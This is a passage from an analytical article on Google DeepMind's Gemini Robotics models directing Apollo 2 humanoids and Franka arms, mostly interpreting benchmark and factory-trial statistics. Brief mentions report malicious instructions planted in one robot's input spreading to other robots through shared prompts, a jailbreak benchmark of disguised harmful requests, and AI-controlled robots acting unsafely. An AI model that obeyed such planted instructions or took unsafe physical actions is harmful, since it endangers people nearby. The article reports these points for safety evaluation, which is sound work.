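The ER model then calls the VLA as a tool. A tool is a program whose name, purpose and inputs a developer has described to the model. According to Google's *Robotics with streaming*, the ER model writes out a tool's name and inputs, ordinary software passes the call to the robot, and the result comes back to the model, which picks the next call. A tool can also be much simpler than the VLA. In Google's *Orkestrasi tugas*, the Indonesian edition of a guide to task orchestration, the ER model puts a blue block in an orange bowl by sending table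 coordinates to a simulated arm.

A practical reason to keep the planning model from controlling the motors directly is that unsafe actions can damage the robot. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes an evaluation in which a leading general-purpose model steered a robot's hand directly. The researchers halted the tests on real robots after unsafe actions damaged the hardware.

How much each instruction covers matters more for a humanoid than for an arm on a table. If the ER model sends "walk to the bin" and then "take out the bag", the VLA can complete the first instruction by stopping anywhere near the bin, and the grasp has to start from there. If the ER model sends only "take the bag out of the bin", the VLA can choose a stance that suits the grasp. Broader instructions give the ER model fewer natural points to check the work, but they are probably worth it for combined walking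 and manipulation.

The ER model doesn't respond to video on its own. Google's solution is a "heartbeat", in which the developer's software sends the latest camera image and a short written prompt about once a second. The model must confirm that the step is going well, send the next instruction, or report that the whole task is finished. The heartbeat can continue while the robot moves, so the model can detect a slipping grasp before the movement ends.

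This should also reduce waiting. Google says that ER 2 can direct a task without "stop-and-think" pauses, but The Next Web reported that the robots still pause over moves a person makes without thinking. Planning during a movement prevents a pause only if the planning finishes before the movement does.

### When the bin has moved

Suppose a user asks Apollo 2 to throw away a ball of paper on the floor. The bin usually stands by the desk, but somebody has moved it to the door. With the tools in Google's documentation, the job could go like this:

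1. The ER model plans to pick up the paper, drop it in the bin by the desk, and check the floor. It calls the VLA with "pick up the ball of paper".
2. The robot crouches and closes its hand. The ER model acknowledges each heartbeat until an image shows the paper in the hand.
3. The ER model sends "drop the paper in the bin by the desk", and the robot walks there.
4. No bin is in view. The VLA may stop, or it may head for a cardboard box that looks similar. After several images without progress, the ER model drops the instruction.
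5. It sends "turn left slowly". The bin comes into view, and the ER model sends "drop the paper in the bin by the door". The robot walks over with the paper still in its hand.
6. The paper hits the rim and lands on the floor. The ER model sends the robot to pick it up and try again, without restarting the job.
7. If the robot can't find a bin at all, the ER model sends the user a message asking where it is.

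The user could also interrupt the robot at the desk and say, "it's by the door now". The robot needs separate speech software to reply aloud because ER 2 outputs only text.

The hardest part is probably noticing that the bin is gone. An image without a bin looks much the same whether somebody has moved the bin or the robot hasn't turned far enough to see it. If the ER model gives up too early, it sends the robot on a needless search, and if it waits too long, the robot wanders around with the paper.

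Retries can help a lot when the ER model detects failures. If a robot grasps the paper in 60% of attempts and gets one retry after each failure, it succeeds in 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 84% of cases. If the ER model detects only 82% of the failures, the rate is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.82 × 0.6 ≈ 80%. Both figures assume the second attempt is as likely to work as the first, but it is less likely to work if the paper has rolled under the desk.

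In cases like that, the ER model should recognise that the robot can't do the job and ask for help. Google DeepMind introduced the ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark in July to test this. According to Parada, it measures whether an ER model can predict that a task is impossible, ask a person for help when uncertain, and refuse unsafe tool calls. Testing these abilities together makes sense because a model could stay safe by asking for help at every step, but it would then be of no use.

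### How well ER 2 tracks progress

Google reports two main tests of progress tracking. One is moment finding, in which the model watches a video and identifies when something happened, such as when a cup became full. Google's *Video understanding* includes a sample prompt that asks for the second at which a task was completed, or an empty answer if it never was. ER 2 achieved 91.3% accuracy and a mean absolute distance of 0.96 seconds in moment finding.

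The mean absolute distance is the average size of the timing error:

mean absolute distance = (1/n) · Σ |t_model − t_actual|

Here n is the number of answers. If a bag comes free of a bin at 12.0 seconds and the model answers 12.8, the error is 0.8 seconds. An answer of 11.2 has the same error but could be worse, because the robot might start walking with the bag still caught.

The two figures don't show that ER 2 is within 0.96 seconds in 91.3% of cases. Google doesn't say in its announcement how close an answer must be to count as accurate. The 0.96 seconds is also an average, so individual errors could be much larger or smaller. If 91 answers out of 100 were off by 0.2 seconds and the other 9 by 8.6 seconds, the mean would still be about 0.96.

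The 0.96-second figure doesn't include the time the model takes to respond. A model could identify the exact moment a cup became full but take five seconds to do it, and the cup would overflow. Google says that ER 2 runs four times as fast as much larger models with similar accuracy. But with the one-second heartbeat, the model doesn't see an event that happens just after one image for about a second, and it then needs time to respond. A robot walking at 0.3 m/s covers 30 cm in that second. The ER model can therefore decide when to start the next step, but the VLA has to decide when to stop walking or close the fingers.

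In the other test, progress classification, the model judges how much of a task is complete by choosing one of five ranges, from 0–20% to 80–100%. ER 2 was right 57.4% of the time. According to Google DeepMind, ER 1.6 scored 42.7% and the best competing general-purpose model scored 46.2%. Random guessing would score about 20%.

A wrong answer isn't always serious. If a robot has finished 39% of a task and the model chooses 40–60%, the answer counts as completely wrong, but the robot would probably do the same thing next. Mistaking 70% for 90% could matter more, since the ER model might move on with the bag half out of the bin. Google DeepMind also tested whether ER 2 could tell success from failure in a video, which is closer to the decision a robot has to make. It was right 82.4% of the time. If errors were independent, it would judge all ten steps of a task correctly in 0.824¹⁰ ≈ 14% of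 cases. Repeated checks should catch some errors, though looking again from the same angle may repeat the mistake.

Google DeepMind also measured how well ER 2 directed tasks when different systems carried out its instructions.

| What carried out the instructions | ER 1.6 | ER 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A person teleoperating a robot | 63.6% | 74.0% |
| A VLA on a real robot | 48.6% | 60.0% |
| A VLA in simulation | 37.4% | 42.9% |

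The score with a human operator is the best measure of planning, because a person rarely fails at physical steps such as picking up a mug. With the operator, ER 2 still fell 26 points short of a perfect score. If these are success rates on the same tasks, the real VLA achieved about 81% (60/74) of what the operator did, and planning and progress tracking would account for more of the lost performance (26 points) than movement (14 points). The operator may also have made up for vague instructions, which would make the planner's share larger still.

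### Sharing work between Apollo 2 and a Franka robot

Apollo 2 and the Franka Duo worked together in the July collaboration. A picture from Google DeepMind shows them side by side at a workbench with a grey tote. The pairing makes sense because Apollo 2 can fetch things and the Duo's grippers are good at precise work.

ER 2 divides the job and assigns the parts. Google's developer documentation describes robots that share the state of a task and delegate parts of it through a common session with the model. It also includes a tool for messaging the user or another robot. The messages are ordinary sentences that software both delivers and speaks aloud, so people in the room can hear what the robots are arranging.

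Agentpedia's *Gemini Robotics ER 2 developer guide*, a third-party guide to Google's sample code, describes a list of named partners that each robot's software can contact. Each robot could then have its own ER session and negotiate with the others. Google's announcements don't specify whether the July demonstration used separate sessions or a shared one. The guide recommends that developers write down what each robot can do and have ordinary software reject unsuitable assignments. For example, if the ER model assigned the Duo to fetch a tote from across the room, the software would reject the assignment because the Duo can't walk.

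Plain-language messages between robots are easy to inspect, but *When the World Is the Test Suite* reports that malicious instructions planted in one robot's input can spread to others through shared prompts. Software that checks every assignment would limit the damage.

The documentation has no special procedure for timing a handover. With the tools it provides, Apollo 2 could put the tote on the bench, step back and send "the tote is ready". The Duo's ER model would check the camera image before prompting its VLA to start. The timing doesn't need to be exact because the tote can safely sit on the bench for a minute.

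Passing an object from hand to hand is much harder. Apollo 2 must let go after the Duo has a firm grip, but soon enough that the two don't pull against each other. An object dropped from 1 m reaches the floor in √(2 × 1 / 9.81) ≈ 0.45 seconds, about half the average timing error of ER 2. The robots would need to use the forces at their hands to time the release, with controllers that respond far faster than ER 2.

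Developers also have to decide what happens if one robot fails. Suppose the Duo drops a part while Apollo 2 is bringing the next tote. The ER model could have Apollo 2 wait, pick up the part itself, or ask a person for help. If the Duo loses its connection, it may not send a message, so Apollo 2 needs a limit on how long it waits. Agentpedia advises putting a robot into a safe hold when its session drops, and cancelling queued commands when the situation changes. If queued commands aren't cancelled, Apollo 2 might put a tote down where the Duo's stuck arm is now resting.

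### Carrying one object together

Two robots can share a plan and divide a job without ever touching the same object at the same time. Carrying a table together requires physical cooperation, because each robot's movements immediately affect the other. Google DeepMind describes its robots handing over work and dividing labour. These claims are about shared planning, and they don't establish that the robots can carry something together.

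Suppose two humanoids carry a long box in the same direction, one walking at 0.30 m/s and the other at 0.28 m/s. After one second, their hands should be 2 cm closer together or further apart, but the box doesn't shrink or stretch. If the arms give way like a spring with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, the force on each robot is 20 newtons after one second and 40 newtons after two. Forward pulls of that size made the least prepared of Yeom and colleagues' controllers fail nearly every time.

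When two robots carry a load together, each has to sense the force and adjust its arms and steps within a fraction of a second, so a message asking the other to slow down would arrive too late to be much use. If one stumbles, the other also has to cope with a sudden change in load. The same applies when a humanoid carries a table with a person, who will change speed without warning. ER 2 could choose the route and coordinate the lift, but the VLA and the low-level controller would have to make the rapid adjustments.

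### Stopping when a person comes close

Earlier versions had some ability to detect people. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, which covers version 1.5, says that the models are designed to stop work when somebody enters the robot's area, but that this feature is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". In one example, given a video of a child near an electrical outlet, the model identifies the risk of a shock and puts the last possible moment to intervene at 3.5 seconds.

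In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for this kind of judgement. They used generative models to turn real accounts of injuries into images and videos in which a safe scene becomes dangerous. The benchmark tests whether a model recognises the risk and triggers an intervention. It also covers limits that depend on the robot's body, since a box one robot can lift safely may be too heavy for another.

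On Google DeepMind's test of detecting people within 1 m, ER 2 scored 93.0%, compared with 51.1% for ER 1.6 and 83.4% for the best competing model the company listed. Its score for following safety instructions was 97.9%, up from 47.2%. An error rate of 7% in detecting people is still far too high for a person's only protection from a 75 kg machine. The detection score also doesn't separate missed people from false alarms, and missed people are much more dangerous.

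The image rate is another limit. A person walking at 1.4 m/s who is 2 m away in one heartbeat image can be 0.6 m away in the next. The model may interpret both images correctly and still recognise the approach too late. Agentpedia therefore recommends an independent proximity sensor with an emergency stop that doesn't depend on the ER model. Google DeepMind tells users not to rely on ER 2 for safety-critical work.

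A separate stop is also useful because Google tells developers that, when the ER model calls tools, it should wait for one physical action to finish before choosing another. This prevents the model from ordering a grasp while the robot is still walking, but a stop command must work during the walk.

ER 2 waits for the person to leave before it resumes work, but it should also look at the room again. The person may have taken the bin away or left a chair in the robot's path, which the robot would hit if it followed its old plan. A robot that stops for everyone who passes may also get little done in a busy room.

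### Why cutting the power can make a humanoid fall

An industrial arm bolted to the floor usually has brakes that lock its joints when the power goes off, so cutting the power is a good way to make it safe. A humanoid, however, needs its motors to stay upright and collapses if its joints go limp.

Brakes on every joint would only partly solve the problem. A robot standing still on both feet could lock its joints and stay up, but a robot in the middle of a step could fall. Suppose its centre of mass is 0.9 m above the floor, 5 cm ahead of the middle of the supporting foot, and moving forward at 0.3 m/s. To come to rest without another step, it would need support about 0.05 + 0.3/3.3 ≈ 0.14 m ahead of the middle of that foot. The toes of a 22 cm foot reach only 0.11 m ahead, so the robot needs another step, which it can't take with locked legs.

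If Apollo 2 topples forward, its head can land more than 1.5 m from its feet, so the fall could injure someone standing 1 m away, the distance in Google DeepMind's proximity test. Cutting the robot's power at that distance could be more dangerous than letting it finish the step.

In a safer stop, the robot puts both feet on the floor, slows its arms and keeps its balance controller running. It could then kneel or sit before switching off. If it is holding a heavy bag, it should also bring the bag closer to its body or put it down. But this stop depends on the motors, sensors and balance controller, and a fault in one of them may be the reason for stopping. If the balance controller has failed, the robot may fall whether or not the power stays on. Designers then have to soften the fall or keep people further away.

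The International Organization for Standardization began work on ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial mobile robots that must actively balance, including those on legs. In 2025 it was a working draft, an early stage before national standards bodies vote on a text. Such projects often take about three years, so publication around 2028 would be normal. Until then, a wheeled Apollo 2 is much easier to approve for work near people.

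### Steering around hazards in version 2.5

*Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) criticizes software that monitors a robot and blocks unsafe actions, because stopping the robot protects people but also interrupts its work. In a household, a harmless instruction may lead to danger only partway through the task, so the robot needs to deal with the danger and still finish the job.

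Gemini Robotics 2.5 is meant to handle more of the hazard avoidance in the VLA. Google DeepMind says the model steers away from hazards during a movement, so a robot reaching for a bag could move its arm around a glass. The VLA is much better suited to this than an ER model that sees about one image a second.

A humanoid's legs limit how quickly it can change course. Suppose a robot has to shift its body 30 cm sideways to avoid a person. If it has two seconds, speeding up for one and braking for the other, it must accelerate sideways at 0.3 m/s². With its centre of mass 0.9 m high, this moves the zero-moment point (ZMP) by about 3 cm, which is less than half the width of a 10 cm wide foot. If the robot has only one second, it needs 1.2 m/s² and the ZMP moves 11 cm. It would then have to place a foot well out to the side, where the person may be standing. Spotting hazards early therefore helps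 the robot stay upright as well as avoid a collision.

Google DeepMind reports gains in safe task completion of 33% near obstacles and 43% near people. Safe completion is a more useful measure than completion alone, because a robot can finish a task and still endanger someone. *When the World Is the Test Suite* cites simulated tests in which tabletop policies succeeded more than 90% of the time but behaved unsafely in 18% to 28% of runs. In another set of household tasks, 38% to 56% of successful runs broke at least one safety rule.

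The gains are probably measured against Gemini Robotics 2, but we can't tell from the percentages how often that model completed its tasks safely. The figures could be relative gains or percentage points. If the older model succeeded safely in 50% of attempts near people, a relative gain of 43% would raise the rate to about 72%, and a gain of 43 percentage points to 93%. A relative gain seems more likely, because the 30% to 100% gains in ordinary success rates from the same release were relative.

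Since no rate can exceed 100%, the gains do set an upper limit on the starting rates:

| Setting | Highest possible starting rate, if the gain is relative | Highest possible starting rate, if it is in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Near obstacles | 75% | 67% |
| Near people | 70% | 57% |

On either reading, the baseline model failed to complete its task safely in at least 30% of attempts near people. Some of those failures may have been harmless, such as stopping early or dropping an object far from anybody. The new rate of safe completion could be anything up to 100%, and a robot that works beside people all day would need a rate very close to 100%.

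## What the tests measured and how far they reach

The most useful public scores for judging whether a humanoid can empty a bin are for Gemini Robotics 2, not 2.5. In July, Google DeepMind measured how often Apollo 2 could pick things up from a table, a shelf and the floor, and finish jobs such as tying a rubbish bag. Version 2.5 is better known for a 96% success rate in a trial at two Mercedes-Benz plants, but the published accounts describe only the robot's arms and hands.

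### The July scores

humanoid.guide lists these results for version 2, taken from Google DeepMind's charts.

| Robot and hands | Task | Success rate | Did the robot have to walk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo 2, Inspire hands | Pick up from a table | 68.4% | Not reported |
| Apollo 2, Inspire hands | Pick up from the floor | 45.7% | Not reported, but it had to bend or crouch |
| Apollo 2, Inspire hands | Pick up from a shelf | 76.3% | Not reported |
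| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Unscrew a light bulb | 92% | Probably not |
| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Screw in a light bulb | 36% | Probably not |
| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Tie a rubbish bag | 44% | Probably not |
| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Seal a ziplock bag | 40% | Probably not |
| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Use a dustpan | 32% | Not reported |
| Franka Duo, gripper | Pick and place | 74.2% | No, it has no legs |
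| Franka Duo, gripper | Sort various tools into kits | 78.9% | No, it has no legs |
| Franka Duo, gripper | Insert parts precisely | 89.6% | No, it has no legs |

The three pick-up scores come closest to measuring walking and manipulation together because they are for whole-body manipulation, but a robot can move its whole body without taking a step. If the testers put Apollo 2 in front of the table before each attempt, its 68.4% score measures balance, reach and grasp. The score would be much more impressive if the robot started on the other side of the room, because it would then also cover walking to the table and choosing where to stop. The watering-can task shows that version 2 could walk to an object and pick it up at least once, but these scores may not measure how often it could do so.

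The floor score matters most for cleaning, because a lot of rubbish ends up on the floor. It is also the lowest of the three, as expected, since it is difficult to bend without tipping over. However, the objects on the floor may also have been harder to grasp than the ones on the shelf, so the difficulty of bending may not explain the whole gap.

Tying a rubbish bag and using a dustpan are the hand tests closest to emptying a bin and sweeping, but each covers only part of the job. Emptying a bin also requires pulling the bag out and carrying it away, and sweeping a room with a broom takes many steps. Google DeepMind describes version 2's success rates as medium to high for whole-body tasks and grippers, but not for many-fingered hands.

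A small change in a task can greatly affect the success rate. Using the same hand, the robot succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in. A bulb already in its socket is lined up with the thread, so the robot only has to grip and turn it. To screw one in, the robot has to find the thread and keep the bulb straight while turning it. Changing a bin bag may be similar, since lifting out the old bag should be easier than fitting a new one over the rim. A test that covered only removal could therefore make a robot look much more useful than it is.

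The product of the floor and bag-tying scores, about 20%, is not a good estimate of how often Apollo 2 could do both, because the two tests used different hands and skills tested separately often fail in combination.

### How many attempts lie behind the scores

All five SharpaWave scores are multiples of 4%, as they would be with 25 attempts per task. The dustpan score would then be 8 successes and the bag-tying score 11. With 50 attempts, scores could be any multiple of 2%, and the chance that all five would be multiples of 4% is about 1 in 32. So 25 is a good guess, but it is inferred from the percentages and assumes that each attempt either passed or failed.

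A small test leaves a wide range of possible success rates. One common way to calculate a 95% interval, which would contain the true rate in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the whole test, is

(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured success rate, n is the number of attempts, and z is 1.96. For the dustpan, with p = 0.32 and n = 25, the interval runs from about 17% to 52%. For the rubbish bag, it runs from 27% to 63%. These intervals overlap, so Version 2 might have been just as good with a dustpan as with a bag. The gap between the two light-bulb scores is far too large to attribute to chance.

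At least two of the three pick-up tests seem to have been larger. If each attempt passed or failed, a score of 76.3% requires at least 38 attempts (29 successes), and 45.7% requires at least 35 (16 successes). The table score could come from as few as 19 (13 successes). Larger tests could give the same rounded percentages, so the intervals below are the widest that fit the scores.

| Pick-up from | Smallest test that fits | 95% interval |
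|---|---|---|
| Table | 13 of 19 | 46% to 85% |
| Floor | 16 of 35 | 30% to 62% |
| Shelf | 29 of 38 | 61% to 87% |

The scores support the claim that picking things up was harder from the floor than from a shelf, because even with these small numbers, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. They don't establish that it was harder from a table than from a shelf, since that difference could easily be luck.

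### More than 200 tasks for version 2.5

Google DeepMind tested version 2.5 far more broadly. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) describes laboratory tests on more than 200 real tasks, such as serving food with tongs, tying a bow on a gift box and transferring liquid with a pipette. The gains of 30% to 100% in success rates and 20% to 30% in speed come from these tests.

These tasks require skilled hands, but a robot can do them all while standing still. Neither 凤凰网 nor Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) gives Gemini Robotics 2.5 scores for picking things up from the floor, emptying a bin or sweeping. The July scores are therefore still the best available guide to those jobs, even though the model has since been updated.

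Applying the new gains to the old scores would be a mistake. A 30% to 100% gain would raise the floor score from 45.7% to between 59% and 91%, but it would also raise the Franka Duo's 78.9% for sorting tools to at least 103%, which is impossible. That score can rise by at most 27%, and the 89.6% for precise insertion by at most 12%. Google DeepMind must have measured the gains on a harder set of tasks, averaged them over groups of tasks, or compared 2.5 with a weaker baseline. In each case, the gains are little help in estimating how often Apollo 2 can now pick up rubbish.

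A direct comparison would also take more attempts than the July tests seem to have had. Testers would need about 200 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 46% to 59% at the usual 5% significance level. They would need only a dozen or two to detect a doubling to 91%.

The gains are still large for the tasks Google DeepMind tested. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, a robot that succeeds 30% more often and works 20% faster completes about 1.6 times as many tasks an hour, and one at the top of both ranges completes 2.6 times as many.

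凤凰网 points out that another high score from the November release belongs to Gemini 4 Argon, so it isn't a result for version 2.5. The score comes from ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a benchmark that uses hundreds of harmful requests disguised as ordinary ones to test whether someone can trick a robot's AI into doing something dangerous. Argon resisted 99.5% of them, compared with 82% for ER 2. The benchmark tests which requests a model accepts, so the score isn't evidence of how well a robot moves.

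### The Mercedes-Benz trial

WardsAuto's *Mercedes uses AI and humanoid robotics in production overhaul* describes an earlier Mercedes-Benz pilot of Apollo robots at the company's Digital Factory Campus in Berlin-Marienfelde, with AI support from Google DeepMind. The 2.5 trial took place further from laboratory conditions, on working production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany.

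The job was kitting, which means gathering the parts for each car before the car reaches the workers who fit them. Apollo 2 took loose metal brackets out of bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. The ER model tracked the workflow, while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands. According to Monitor's *Googlova umetna inteligenca v Mercedesovih tovarnah razvršča avtomobilske dele* (2026), the robot used the SharpaWave hand.

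This task is hard because brackets in a heap can hook together, lie under one another or reflect light into the camera, and the heap changes every time the robot removes one. The robot also has to pick the right bracket at the right time. If the ER model loses track of the current step, the robot can put the wrong part in the container even when its grasp is perfect.

None of the accounts by 凤凰网, Gasgoo and Monitor mentions walking or specifies whether Apollo 2 had legs or the wheeled base. The robot most likely worked at a fixed station, with the bins and containers within reach. It would be wrong to cite the 96% as a success rate for walking and manipulation together.

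Google DeepMind also left out most of the details an engineer would want about the trial. 凤凰网 reports that the duration, the number of attempts and the pace of the line are missing. Monitor adds the number of parts, the robot's speed, how often people had to help, and any comparison with human workers.

The number of human interventions is missing, and it could change what the 96% result means. If a worker untangled two brackets and the robot then picked one up, a tester could record a success, a failure or no attempt. The 96% might also include second tries, in which case the robot's first grasps failed more than 4% of the time. If it counts only first tries, a system that noticed 82% of its failures, as ER 2 did in its video tests, and tried again once would finish about 99% of the time.

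### What 96% means on a production line

At a 96% success rate, the robot fails once in 25 attempts on average. The chance of 25 successes in a row is

0.96²⁵ ≈ 36%

and the chance of 100 in a row is less than 2%. If each attempt took 30 seconds, the robot would make 960 attempts in an eight-hour shift and fail about 38 times.

The calculation applies only if attempts are independent, which they rarely are in a factory. One badly tangled bin may cause several failures. Suppose the robot succeeds 99% of the time with half the bins and 93% with the rest. The average is still 96%, but the chance of 25 successes in a row from a randomly chosen bin rises to about 47%. Clustered failures are also easier to manage, because a worker who sees a bad bin can replace it.

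The definition of an attempt matters even more. If 96% is the success rate for single brackets and each car needs a container of ten, the robot would fill only 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 66% of containers correctly and would need constant checking. If 96% is the rate for complete containers, the robot handles each bracket correctly about 99.6% of the time and would be close to useful.

The precision of the result depends on the number of attempts, which could be anything from a morning's work to several weeks' worth.

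| If the trial had | 95% interval for the success rate | Failures per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 25 attempts | 80% to 99% | 7 to 195 |
| 100 attempts | 90% to 98% | 16 to 98 |
| 1,000 attempts | 95% to 97% | 30 to 54 |

A trial on two working lines probably produced more than 25 attempts, but even 1,000 wouldn't be enough to demonstrate very high reliability. Testers would need about 3,000 attempts without a failure to be 95% confident that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts.

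Some failures are also much worse than others. If the hand misses a bracket, the robot can try again and lose only a few seconds. If it drops one on the floor, somebody may have to pick it up. Putting the wrong bracket in a slot is the most troublesome failure, because people may not notice until a worker tries to fit the bracket to a car. The accounts of the trial don't break the 4% down by type of failure.

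Abel (2026), in *Google DeepMind presenta Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls a 96% success rate notable for a robot but argues that a 4% failure rate matters on a car line, where a person does the same job with practically no errors. That seems right if the question is whether the robot could replace a worker today. It is a weaker objection to Google DeepMind's claim, since the company presented the trial as a proof of concept.

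### Speed and dexterity

A robot can also be too slow for a job that it always completes. Suppose a line starts a new car every 60 seconds and each car needs five brackets, which gives the robot 12 seconds per bracket. If it takes 20, it falls another 40 seconds behind with every car. The 20% to 30% gain in speed from the laboratory tests would help, but a 25% faster robot would still need 16 seconds per bracket.

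There is even less public evidence on walking speed. In July, Parada acknowledged that the robots needed to move faster, right after describing the watering-can task. The 2.5 gain is in the time to complete laboratory tasks, which a robot can shorten by grasping faster without walking any faster.

Google DeepMind was similarly open about dexterity in July, when Parada wrote that the company was still working on the precision and speed needed to match humans. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids*, also judged that dexterity lagged behind the advance in whole-body control. The Mercedes-Benz result suggests progress. In July, Apollo 2 with SharpaWave hands failed more than half its attempts at four of the five listed tasks, but by November the same type of hand was succeeding 96% of the time at a job on a production line.

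The comparison has limits because a plastic bag isn't rigid like a bracket. The model also had a few weeks of extra training for the factory job, and the July scores may not reflect similar preparation. Reaching 96% on a new factory task in that time is still a considerable achievement. Engineers could plausibly repeat the process for other jobs with rigid parts, but bags, cloths and cables would be harder.

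### How much the factory trial adds

The best reason to take the trial seriously is that Google DeepMind didn't control all the conditions. Researchers in a laboratory can choose the objects, lighting and layout, often in ways that unintentionally favour the robot, whereas a car plant has its own parts, containers and schedule. Cardenas reported only a small drop in performance on the real line, which is encouraging because many robots that do well in a laboratory fail after a change as small as a different table.

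The trial also tested planning and manipulation together. The ER model had to follow a sequence set by the cars on the line while the VLA handled a changing heap of parts. Earlier tests mostly scored those abilities separately, so a high success rate for both together is more informative than another high score for grasping.

The trial may, however, weaken the case for walking. If Apollo 2 stood at one station, it was doing the kind of job where legs help least. Industrial arms with cameras have picked parts out of bins for years, and an arm bolted to the floor can't fall over. A humanoid is worth its extra cost and risk mainly if it can do several jobs in different parts of a plant, or carry the full container to the line itself.

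Independent evidence would resolve more of this uncertainty than another demonstration. In July, humanoid.guide noted that all the scores came from Google DeepMind and asked whether whole-body control would work outside curated demonstrations, at speeds useful for real work. So far, only the company's partners could check this for version 2.5. Abel says they include Apptronik, Agile Robots and Boston Dynamics.

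A fairly simple test would answer the question by having Apollo 2 start from 100 different positions in a room, walk to a bin, take out the bag and carry it to the door, with nobody allowed to touch the robot or the bin. The testers would report how often it finished, how long it took, how often it fell and where each failed attempt went wrong. If it succeeded 46 times, the 95% interval for its success rate would run from about 37% to 56%. That result would look worse than 96%, but it would measure walking and manipulation in the same attempt.
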